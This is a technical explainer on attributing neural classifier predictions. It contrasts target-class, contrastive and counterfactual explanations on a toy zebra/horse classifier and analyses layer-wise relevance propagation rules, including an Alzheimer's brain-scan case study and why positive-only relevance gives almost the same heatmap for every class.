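# Contrastive, positive-versus-negative and target-class explanations of neural classifier predictions: what each question asks

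## Scores, classes and the questions an explanation can answer

A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by animal species, medical scans by finding, or short biographies by occupation. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training sets the weights that produce these scores. There may be millions of weights, so someone who reads "zebra" under a photograph cannot tell directly what in the photograph led to that prediction.

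Researchers have spent more than a decade building methods to find out. Many return a coloured overlay on the image, and two overlays for the same photograph and network can look quite different. Sometimes one of the methods is faulty, but often the two answer different questions. "Why zebra?" can mean "What produced the zebra score?" or "What made the zebra score higher than the horse score?", and the answers can differ on which part of the animal matters most.

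### From features to probabilities

A typical classifier works in two stages. Many layers of computation turn the raw input into a list of numbers, the features, each of which measures some pattern in the input. A last linear layer then turns the features into scores. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, write the second stage as a matrix with one row of weights per class. To get the score of class $c$, the network multiplies each feature $h_i$ by the weight that class $c$ has for it and adds up the results:

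$$z_c = \sum_i w_{c,i}\, h_i$$

This raw score is the logit of the class. (Most real networks also add a constant for each class, which the example below leaves out.) A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so classifiers usually finish with the softmax, a function that turns all the logits together into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect these probabilities.

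Real classifiers have hundreds or thousands of features, which rarely have names, but a toy classifier with three named features and three classes is enough to show the problem. Suppose the photograph shows an animal with a horse's build, stripes on its front half and plain brown hide behind, roughly like the extinct quagga. The feature values are 2 for body shape, 1 for stripes and 1 for plain hide. The table lists each triple in that order.

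| Class | Weights | Weight × feature | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2, 3, −1) | (4, 3, −1) | 6 | 0.705 |
| Horse | (2, −1, 2) | (4, −1, 2) | 5 | 0.260 |
| Elephant | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.035 |

The prediction is zebra, and horse has the second-highest logit, only slightly lower. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a class that leads another by one logit is about 2.7 times as probable.

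### An attribution explains one number

The middle column of the table is the simplest case of an attribution, which is a number for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed to a chosen output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines attributions for one output at a time. For a chosen output $c$, the method returns one value per input feature, $R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N$, for the score $S_c$. For an image, the features are pixels, and arranging the values in the shape of the image gives a heatmap. Red usually marks the pixels that raise the chosen score, and blue the pixels that lower it.

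Features that raise the output being explained are positive evidence, and features that lower it are negative evidence. For the zebra logit, body shape and stripes are positive evidence and a plain hide is negative evidence. These labels only make sense for a specified output, since stripes are negative evidence for the horse logit.

The target class is the class whose score someone chooses to explain, and it need not be the predicted class. Ancona and colleagues note that people usually pick the correct class for the image, which differs from the predicted class when the model misclassifies the image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) makes the class an argument of the attribution function, alongside the model and the image, so one image has as many attribution maps as the model has outputs. This is useful in medical imaging, where one scan can show several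 abnormalities. In *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), each abnormality that is present and has an annotated location gets its own heatmap, computed from that abnormality's raw logit. Training then compares each heatmap only with the annotations for the same abnormality.

Even after a class is picked, an explanation can address either its logit or its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) faced this choice in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, an early paper on heatmaps for image networks. One of their two techniques searched for an artificial image that scores as high as possible for a given class. They maximised the logit because a search can also raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' logits. In the toy classifier, if the horse logit fell from 5 to 3, the zebra probability would rise from 0.705 to 0.909 while the zebra logit stayed at 6. Simonyan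 and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and reported that the images were less visually prominent. This is fairly weak support for choosing the logit because it rests on how the pictures looked.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on DeepLIFT, gives a better argument for using the logit. In its example, a network outputs a single probability whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, and contributions are measured from a baseline where both inputs are zero and the probability is 0.5. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole rise of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, so the inputs split the same rise and $x_1$ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled.

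*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that gradients of the probability best capture the effect of an input on a given class output. I don't think either the logit or the probability is always the better choice, since they are different quantities and a user might reasonably want to know about either.

Leaving the choice unstated does cause trouble. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers have adapted one popular heatmap method to a newer kind of image network, found that some papers did not clearly specify which number their gradients referred to. It also found that outputs with different technical meanings looked similar when shown as heatmaps, although "they do not necessarily explain the same object".

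An explanation can also measure how sensitive a score is to a feature or how much the feature contributed to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula for capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds \$10 through the second investment and \$1.05 through the first. But someone who put in \$100,000 and \$1,000 got \$105,000 of the final capital from the first investment and \$10,000 from the second. The heatmaps of Simonyan and colleagues show sensitivity without its sign. For the zebra logit they would give (2, 3, 1), which ranks stripes first and doesn't show that plain hide lowers the score. The contributions are (4, 3, −1), so body shape ranks first.

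Methods that measure contributions all give the same answer for the toy classifier because it is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that five common ones give identical attributions for a linear model, and Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), likewise take weight times feature as the standard attribution for such a model. The choice of method matters a good deal for deep networks, which are not linear. With the toy classifier, any difference between two answers must come from the question asked.

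### Five questions for the same three features

Here are five things a user might want to know about the photograph, with the answers that the toy classifier gives.

| Question | What the answer explains | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What made up the score of the predicted class, zebra? | Zebra logit, 6 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2. What counts towards horse, a class the user names? | Horse logit, 5 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
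| 3. Why zebra rather than horse? | Zebra logit minus horse logit, 1 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| 4. Why zebra rather than any other class? | Zebra logit minus the average of the other two, 2 | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| 5. What would have to change for the answer to be horse? | A change of prediction | no value is enough | below 0.75 | above 1.33 |

Designers of explanation tools have sorted user questions in a similar way. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study with 20 designers and related practitioners at IBM, matches methods to question types. Local feature attributions answer "Why", while "How to be that" (what has to change for an input to get a different prediction) calls for other methods. The study lists "Why" and "Why not" as separate types, though the interviewers put them on one card to save time. That was reasonable for an interview, but "why zebra" and "why not horse" have quite different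 answers in the toy classifier.

Body shape is the clearest example. It contributes 4 of the 6 points in the zebra score, more than any other feature, but nothing to the choice of zebra over horse, because it also adds 4 to the horse score. Setting body shape to zero shows that both answers are correct. The zebra logit falls from 6 to 2, but the horse logit also falls from 5 to 1, so the classifier still predicts zebra by the same margin.

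In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the foil. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) takes both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. For a classifier, the fact is normally the predicted class and the foil is some other class. The number to explain is then the difference between the two classes' logits. In a linear model, the attribution is the fact's row of contributions minus the foil's. For example, (4, 3, −1) minus (4, −1, 2) gives (0, 4, −3).

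The arithmetic of a single logit does not guarantee that a heatmap explaining one class will highlight the features that separate it from similar classes, though users may hope for this. In the zebra row, for example, the top feature is one that zebras share with horses. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts explanations into class-level, group-level and contrastive ones. In its husky example, a group-level explanation might highlight general dog features, whereas a class-level explanation would emphasise the fur pattern or the blue eyes that separate huskies from other dogs.

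The same cancellation occurs in real networks. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on the thousand ImageNet classes. They factored the activations just before the last layer into ten recurring visual patterns per class ("concepts") and attributed the difference between two logits to those concepts. Their main example compares beagle with English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. Several concepts with a large effect on the beagle logit also raised the foxhound logit, which cancelled much of their effect on the difference. One beagle concept strongly favoured foxhound, which a ranking for beagle alone does not reveal. More of the concepts favoured beagle when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

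Visser and colleagues split each concept's effect into its effect on the target logit and its effect on the foil logit. The toy classifier contains an example of each pattern they describe. Between zebra and horse, body shape is shared evidence because it adds 4 to each logit, while stripes are directly contrastive because they add 3 to the zebra logit and subtract 1 from the horse logit. Between zebra and elephant, stripes are one-sided because they add 3 to the zebra logit and don't change the elephant logit.

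Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the top two concepts from the activations and measuring the change in the difference between the logits. The contrastive ranking shifted this difference in the predicted direction more than a random ranking did. Its advantage over the ordinary one-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. This is roughly as expected, because a one-class ranking should already include many of the concepts that favour its own class, but there is no particular reason for it to include those that favour the foil. They also warn that the factoring step loses information, so the order and signs of the scores are more reliable than their exact sizes.

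### Evidence against zebra is not evidence for horse

Plain hide scores −3 in the zebra-horse comparison because it lowers the zebra logit by 1 and raises the horse logit by 2, so only a third of the score is evidence against zebra. Stripes score 4, of which 3 is evidence for zebra and 1 is evidence against horse. Plain hide would therefore appear in faint blue on a heatmap of the zebra logit, in a stronger red on a heatmap of the horse logit, and in the strongest colour of the three on a heatmap of the difference.

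A feature can move the horse and zebra scores in the same direction. Body shape is the strongest evidence for horse in the photograph, and it is also evidence for zebra. If the toy classifier had a feature for a trunk, that feature would presumably lower both scores. So a user who wants "the evidence against zebra" has to decide whether that means the features that lower the zebra score or those that favour a rival class. One designer in *Questioning the AI*, who worked on a clinical decision tool, thought users might want to see "both positive and negative evidence" as a guard against bias.

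With only two classes the distinction disappears. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, build explanations on the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure. For a hypothesis $h$, its negation $\bar h$ and some evidence $e$, it is

$$\text{woe}(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \bar h)}$$

In their example, a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so its weight of evidence for flu is $\log 2$. Swapping $h$ and $\bar h$ changes only the sign, so evidence against flu is evidence for "not flu". But "not flu" is a mixture of a cold, bronchitis, pneumonia and everything else, and a fever that favours flu over the mixture could easily favour pneumonia over flu. With more than two possibilities, the measure therefore needs a named alternative, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues extend it to compare $h$ with any $h'$.

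The same difficulty affects "why zebra rather than any other class?". *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (2019) distinguishes this question from one with a named foil. In its video example, the first question is why the model classified a person as sitting rather than not sitting, and the second is why it chose sitting rather than standing. "Not sitting" has no logit of its own, so someone has to decide how to combine the other classes. In the toy classifier, zebra's margins are (0, 4, −3) over horse and (2, 3, −2) over elephant. Their equal average is the (1, 3.5, −2.5) in the table, where body shape contributes again only because elephant is included. Comparing zebra with horse alone, its strongest rival, would bring body shape back to zero. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues doubt that comparing one class with all the others is useful when there are very many, such as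 one disease against a hundred thousand others. They propose ruling out groups of classes step by step instead, for instance bacterial diseases before the individual viral ones.

The last question in the table, what would have to change for the answer to be horse, has a different kind of answer, which is a changed input or a way to produce one. With everything else fixed, the prediction becomes horse once stripes fall below 0.75 or plain hide rises above about 1.33. Changing body shape alone can't make the prediction horse, because it changes the zebra and horse scores equally. Some researchers call answers of this kind "contrastive". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a smallest set of features "which, if changed, is sufficient to change the prediction", where "smallest" means that no smaller part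 of the set would be sufficient. Stripes alone and plain hide alone are each such a set. The definition doesn't specify a foil, so a change that made the prediction elephant would also count.

In a linear model, the contrastive weights also give the size of the change needed. The zebra-horse margin is 1, and the two classes' weights differ by 4 for stripes and by 3 for plain hide, so closing the margin requires lowering the stripes value by 1/4 or raising the plain-hide value by 1/3. This calculation fails in a deep network, because a feature's effect can change as the input changes. A heatmap of why the network chose zebra over horse may still be a good guide to where to change the input, but it does not show how large the change has to be.

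## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing one class score into evidence for and against

In the toy classifier, weight times feature gives the contribution of each feature to the zebra logit. But someone looking at a photograph wants to know about pixels, and many layers of non-linear computation lie between the pixels and the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to carry the contributions back through those layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one class and divides it among the inputs to the last layer. It then divides each of those shares among the inputs one layer further down, and continues until every pixel has a share. The shares are the relevances, and in every layer they should add up to the score at the start:

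$$z_c = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{last features}} R_i = \dots = \sum_{p \,\in\, \text{pixels}} R_p$$

This property is called conservation, and many different ways of dividing the score satisfy it. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The contributions to the zebra logit are 4, 3 and −1, so their absolute sizes add up to 8 and the rule gives (3, 2.25, 0.75). The total is still 6, but plain hide, which contributed −1, now counts in favour of zebra. They therefore define LRP by constraints that many rules can meet. The rules in common use differ mostly in how they treat negative contributions.

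### The basic rule

Take a neuron $j$ that has already received some relevance $R_j$. During the prediction, each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to it, its own output times the weight of the connection. The basic rule divides $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from the neurons it feeds. The zebra logit is 6, and body shape receives 4/6 of it, which is 4. The relevance scores for all three features are (4, 3, −1), and each equals the feature's value times its weight.

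To propagate relevance one layer further down, suppose that the network computes the three features from the front and rear halves of the animal. The last two columns show how the basic rule divides each feature's relevance.

| Feature | Value | Contribution of front half | Contribution of rear half | Relevance for zebra | To front half | To rear half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
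| Stripes | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Plain hide | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The heatmap would show a red front and a faint blue rear. The plain-hide feature lowers the zebra score, and the stripes on the front half suppress that feature, so the front half gains 0.5 through it. In deep networks, pixels commonly count as positive evidence in this way, by suppressing a feature that counts against the class.

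Neurons in a deep network usually pass their summed input through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The rule divides the relevance according to the inputs alone, whatever the shape of that function, so it doesn't need gradients.

It can be unstable, though, because relevances can become arbitrarily large when positive and negative inputs almost cancel. The stripes value of 1 came from 1.5 and −0.5. If it had come from 10 and −9, the same relevance of 3 would have split into 30 and −27. Bach and colleagues suggest adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, a fix now called the epsilon rule. Some relevance then disappears at each step. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the zebra logit splits into (3.43, 2.57, −0.86), which adds up to only 5.14. Constants that a network adds to its sums (biases) can absorb relevance too, so conservation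 is often approximate in practice.

Bach and colleagues used small images of handwritten digits to test whether negative relevance under the basic rule marks what counts against a class. In the heatmaps for a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top was positive evidence for "4" and negative evidence for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there. They then computed heatmaps of 3s for the wrong class "8" and inverted pixels in order, starting with the most negative. At some intermediate amounts of inversion, the network classified the 3s as 8s. The same procedure worked less well for turning 4s into 9s, producing a noisy blob on top of a stick and raising the score for "9" only moderately. So the pixels with negative relevance did mark what counted against the class, at least for networks trained on simple images where people can also see what is missing.

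Starting LRP from the zebra logit answers the first question in the earlier table, and starting it from the horse logit answers the second. LRP doesn't compare the two logits, so some researchers subtract a second LRP map computed for the competing classes.

### Dividing the two sides separately

The alpha-beta rule, also from Bach and colleagues, avoids the near-cancellation by never adding positive and negative contributions together. It keeps two pools. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_{ij}^-$ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

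$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} \;-\; \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

(Bach and colleagues write $\beta$ with the opposite sign, so their setting of 2 and −1 is $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ here.) The fractions in each pool sum to one, so the positive pool gets $\alpha R_j$ in total and the negative pool gets $-\beta R_j$. Together these add up to $R_j$, as conservation requires.

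For the zebra logit, the positive contributions sum to 4 + 3 = 7 and the negative to −1. With alpha 1 and beta 0, the whole score of 6 is divided among the positive contributions, 4/7 to body shape and 3/7 to stripes. The result is (3.43, 2.57, 0). Plain hide now has zero relevance, and the other two values have shrunk so that the total is still 6.

With alpha 2 and beta 1, the positive pool gets 12 and the negative pool gets −6. Body shape and stripes again split the positive pool 4 to 3, which gives 6.86 and 5.14. The rule divides the negative pool only among negative contributions, and plain hide is the only one, so its contribution of −1 becomes a relevance of −6.

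Changing the strength of plain hide makes this clearer. If it had contributed −5, the zebra logit would have been 2 and alpha 2, beta 1 would have given plain hide −2. If it had contributed only −0.01, the logit would have been 6.99 and its relevance −6.99. The weaker the evidence against zebra, the bluer the heatmap. (At exactly zero the negative fraction becomes zero divided by zero, and the software needs some convention for that case.)

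So the user's choice of beta and the score together determine how much negative relevance each neuron passes down. Bach and colleagues point out that their setting fixes the ratio of negative to positive relevance at 1 to 2 for each neuron, which they say is why their heatmaps of photographs were mostly red. The ratio in the finished heatmap can differ because negative relevance changes sign again further down. In the two-layer example, plain hide would pass on its −6 as −12 to the rear half and +6 to the front. A blue region can still show where something in the input counted against the class, but its size and depth of colour do not measure how much that evidence mattered.

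A third rule weakens negative evidence without giving it a fixed budget. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write this gamma rule as

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \left(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\right)}\, R_j, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves negative ones unchanged. At $\gamma = 0$ it is the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the alpha 1, beta 0 rule. Here are all the rules applied to the same zebra logit.

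| Rule | Body shape | Stripes | Plain hide | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.43 | 2.57 | −0.86 | 5.14 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 3.43 | 2.57 | 0 | 6 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 6.86 | 5.14 | −6 | 6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.69 | 2.77 | −0.46 | 6 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 3.47 | 2.61 | −0.08 | 6 |

Unlike the alpha 2, beta 1 rule, the gamma rule would assign a weaker relevance to a weaker plain-hide contribution in this example. But a user would probably overlook a value of −0.08 in a heatmap.

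All six rows rank body shape above stripes, so someone who only wants the strongest evidence for zebra could use any of them. The choice of row matters much more to someone who wants the evidence against zebra.

### Evidence of Alzheimer's disease in healthy people

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used LRP to find which parts of a brain scan counted as evidence for Alzheimer's disease in a network's decision. They used 969 magnetic resonance scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from a public research collection. The network had four blocks of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole scan, followed by two fully connected layers and a softmax that produced one score for "healthy" and one for "Alzheimer's". It correctly classified 87.96% of 172 test scans from 30 patients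 and 30 healthy people.

Böhle and colleagues used Alzheimer's disease (AD) as the target class for every scan, including those the network classified as healthy. They asked, "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?" They tried beta values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and concentrated on 0, because a small diseased structure surrounded by healthy-looking tissue could lose much of its relevance at higher values. At beta 0, however, the heatmap leaves out all evidence against Alzheimer's, so a healthy person's map shows whatever looked slightly like the disease and none of the tissue that led the network to reject it.

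Böhle and colleagues report that the LRP heatmaps showed much more relevance in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people. For comparison, they ran guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, and its average maps looked quite similar for the two groups. They take this as a sign that LRP picks out relevance specific to Alzheimer's, whereas the gradient method shows what the network is sensitive to in general.

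But much of the difference between the patients' relevance maps and those of healthy people follows from conservation. As the study describes it, LRP divided the Alzheimer's score after the softmax, which typically lay between 0 and 0.5 for healthy people. With beta at 0, no relevance is negative, so a scan with a score of 0.9 has 0.9 units to spread over the brain and a scan with a score of 0.1 has 0.1 units. Apart from what the biases absorb, any scan that the network calls healthy must therefore have less total relevance than any scan it calls Alzheimer's, even if the relevance is in the wrong places. The colours exaggerate the difference, because the scale for both groups came from the patients' average map, with everything below that map's median shown in black. A healthy map with the same pattern and a ninth of the total would look almost empty.

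The toy classifier shows the same effect. The elephant logit is half the zebra logit, but if LRP starts from the probabilities, the elephant map's total relevance is only about a twentieth of the zebra map's. The elephant map would look almost empty, even though the photograph contains a fair amount of evidence for elephant.

Bach and colleagues had instead recommended first subtracting 0.5 from probabilities, so that zero means maximal uncertainty. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.4 and a score of 0.1 becomes −0.4. The healthy scan would then have as much relevance as the patient's scan, but with the opposite sign, and the finding of "little relevance" would disappear without any change to the network.

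Papers differ in the score from which they start LRP. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax first, while *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes the method with a classification score between 0 and 1 as its example. Removing the softmax has its own problem when the user asks about a class that the model rejects, because the logit can be negative. Suppose that two features contribute 1 and −3 to a logit, which is then −2. The LRP rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 assigns all of the −2 to the feature that contributed 1, so the heatmap shows the only evidence for the class in blue, as if it were evidence against the class.

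Conservation fixes the total relevance but not where it goes. Among patients with Alzheimer's scores above 90%, Böhle and colleagues picked the two whose regional patterns differed most. In one, most of the relevance lay in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, while in the other much of it lay in frontal areas. Both patients had nearly the same total relevance, so the difference has to come from how the network used the scans.

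Böhle and colleagues' "gain" measure divides the relevance in each brain region of correctly classified patients by the average for healthy people in the same region. If relevance were distributed across regions in the same way in both groups, every region would have the same gain, equal to the ratio of total relevance in patients to that in healthy people, so the useful information is in how gain differs between regions. They found the highest gains in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and amygdala, where other research has found damage from the disease. However, gain was also the least stable measure when they changed beta. They suspect that higher values of beta leave so little relevance in healthy people that the ratio becomes inflated.

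The most persuasive result is probably the link between relevance and hippocampus size. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, and among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (a correlation of −0.56 at beta 0). Guided backpropagation showed no such link, with a correlation of 0.096. Conservation could explain part of the LRP correlation if patients with a smaller hippocampus also got higher scores, since that would raise relevance everywhere. Dividing each patient's hippocampal relevance by that patient's total would show whether it does, but none of the study's three regional measures does this. The effect of conservation is likely to be limited, because these patients' scores all lie between 0.5 and 1.

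### How researchers choose the settings

Bach and colleagues first compared three settings on photographs, mostly by eye: epsilon = 0.01, epsilon = 100, and alpha = 2 with beta = 1. The small epsilon gave the finest detail and the most negative evidence, while the large one gave coarser maps with less negative evidence. They suggest that a large epsilon damps neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, and that these neurons may produce much of the negative relevance. They describe this as a qualitative argument that they checked on a small number of images.

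Böhle and colleagues could judge beta against an outside standard because they knew which parts of the brain the disease affects. The correlation with hippocampal volume weakened from −0.56 at beta 0 to −0.36 at beta 1, which they count in favour of settings near 0. The check is sensible, but it assumes that the network relies on the hippocampus as a neurologist would. If a researcher picks beta because the heatmaps match known anatomy, that match isn't independent evidence that the network learned the anatomy.

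Many users now combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers for microscope images of tissue, applies the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer at the end of the network and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. One attraction of such a composite is that the last layer, where the weights for different classes diverge, keeps its signs. The two-layer zebra example shows how much the combination matters:

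| Rule for the logit | Rule for the features | Front half | Rear half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 7 | −1 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | Alpha 1, beta 0 | 4.29 | 1.71 |
| Basic | Alpha 1, beta 0 | 5 | 1 |

The rear half is evidence against zebra in the first row and evidence for it in the other two. In the composite, plain hide still subtracts 1 unit from the rear half, but body shape adds 2. With alpha 1, beta 0 throughout, plain hide has no effect, and in deep image networks that setting can give almost the same heatmap for every class. A reader who sees only the finished heatmap cannot tell which of these combinations produced it.

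More recent work scores the settings. A common test of faithfulness, meaning how well a heatmap matches what the network uses, is to remove the most relevant parts of the image first and record how quickly the class score falls. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports the resulting curves for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, averaged over 1,000 photographs. Faithfulness got worse when beta was too high and when gamma was too low.

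Both results favour settings that show less negative evidence. In the supplement's example for the transformer, gamma 10 was too low and gamma 1,000 was appropriate. For the zebra logit, gamma 1,000 would reduce the relevance of plain hide from −1 to about −0.0009. However, a test that removes the most relevant parts first mainly checks the parts with the most positive relevance. It is a weak test of whether a setting locates the evidence against the class correctly.

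A gamma that is too low can also cause numerical problems. Suppose a neuron has positive inputs totalling 1 and negative inputs totalling −50. The denominator in the gamma rule is then $\gamma - 49$, which is zero when gamma is 49, and the relevances become enormous on either side of that value. Binder and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the negative total divided by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is smaller in size than the positive total. For this neuron, that requires a gamma above 2,500, while the zebra logit meets the condition at any gamma above 1. The balance of inputs differs between neurons and between networks, so a gamma that works well for one may fail for another.

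This makes automatic tuning attractive. The 2026 supplement shows an example from "lifted gamma", a gamma variant that adjusts itself. EVO-LRP, a 2025 method, uses evolutionary search to find settings that score well on measures such as faithfulness. Automatic tuning means researchers don't have to choose settings by eye, but the result can only be as good as the measure that guides the search. If that measure mostly rewards finding the strongest positive evidence, the tuned heatmap may still be a poor guide to what counted against the class.

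The rules above assume that a neuron receives inputs through fixed weights, but a transformer computes its attention weights from the image and multiplies them by other computed values. Applying the method to transformers therefore also requires a rule for dividing relevance between the two factors of each product. Binder and colleagues cite AttnLRP, a 2024 version of the method for transformers, as a case where the gamma rule gave highly faithful explanations.

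Their own paper is about a different property, how far the values in a heatmap can range. They need this because researchers sometimes average the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image, with shifted colours or added noise, and a wider range means that they need more copies for a stable average. For a starting score of 1 and a network of $t$ layers, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and $\beta > 0$ satisfies

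$$\text{sum of positive relevances} \le 2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t, \qquad \text{sum of negative relevances} \ge -2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$$

With one layer and beta 1, the limits on positive and negative relevance are 2 and −1 times the score. The zebra logit reaches both, with 12 units of positive relevance and −6 of negative for a score of 6. With six layers, the limits are 2,048 and −1,024 times the score. At beta 0 there is no negative relevance, and total positive relevance can't exceed the score at any network depth.

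These bounds are worst cases. Larger beta values do make heatmaps less stable in practice, but by much less than the bounds allow. For each of 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues made two separate sets of 25 to 100 altered copies, averaged the heatmaps within each set, and measured how far apart the two averages were. They reported ratios comparing each LRP setting with gradients. Dividing these ratios by one another shows that the averages were roughly three to seven times as far apart at beta 1 as at beta 0, or a little over twice as far apart after they rescaled the maps to a common size.

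Before rescaling, LRP averages settled much faster than gradient averages in all cases. After rescaling, LRP with beta 0 still did better in all cases, but on the transformer the gamma rule did worse than plain gradients at both settings Binder and colleagues tried, 100 and 1,000. This is a reason for caution about using gamma 1,000 on that kind of network, although the setting had looked appropriate there in the faithfulness test. Binder and colleagues explicitly decline to say which attribution method is best overall.

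They do consider it an advantage that the alpha-beta bounds, unlike the corresponding bound for gradients, do not depend on the size of the network's weights. They also use this independence to explain an earlier observation that LRP heatmaps change relatively little when experimenters replace the weights in the upper layers with random numbers. Such stability is useful when averaging over noisy copies of a photograph, but less desirable for someone who wants the heatmap to show what a particular network has learned about zebras, since much of that knowledge is in the weights.

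## When only positive evidence is kept: almost the same heatmap for every class

The LRP rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 divides relevance among positive contributions only, and people probably like it largely because its heatmaps are clean. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used it to explain one photograph twice with VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, first for the class "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles spaniel". The two heatmaps looked the same. The researchers scaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference (the sum of the absolute differences between pixels) was 0.000371. Even if that figure is an average per pixel rather than a sum, it is less than 0.05% of the scale.

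A heatmap like this cannot answer a question about a class the user names, because it hardly depends on the name.

### How relevance loses track of the class

Take two neurons in one layer and two in the layer below. Under the alpha 1, beta 0 rule, each upper neuron divides its relevance among the lower ones in shares that are never negative and add up to one. Suppose that the first upper neuron gives 80% to the left-hand lower neuron and 20% to the right-hand one, while the second gives 30% and 70%. Written as the columns of a matrix, these shares are

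$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrices carries relevance through several such layers. The cosine in the table's last column measures how closely the two columns of the product matrix point in the same direction, and it is 1 when those two columns are proportional.

| Layers | From the first top neuron | From the second top neuron | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
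| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.5625, 0.4375) | 0.99 |

After four layers, it hardly matters which top neuron the relevance came from, because a neuron's pattern over the bottom layer is a weighted average of the patterns of the neurons that feed it. An average with non-negative weights always lies between the patterns it combines, so the patterns can't move apart from one layer to the next, and they move closer whenever the averages include some of the same patterns. In this example, both columns approach (0.6, 0.4), and the difference between them halves with every layer.

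The toy classifier is too shallow to show much of this. With alpha 1, beta 0 throughout, the front half of the animal gets 71% of the relevance for zebra and 33% for horse. But suppose the two halves were neurons with four more layers beneath them, each dividing relevance as $A$ does. The left-hand pixel would then get 60.7% of the relevance for zebra and 58.3% for horse.

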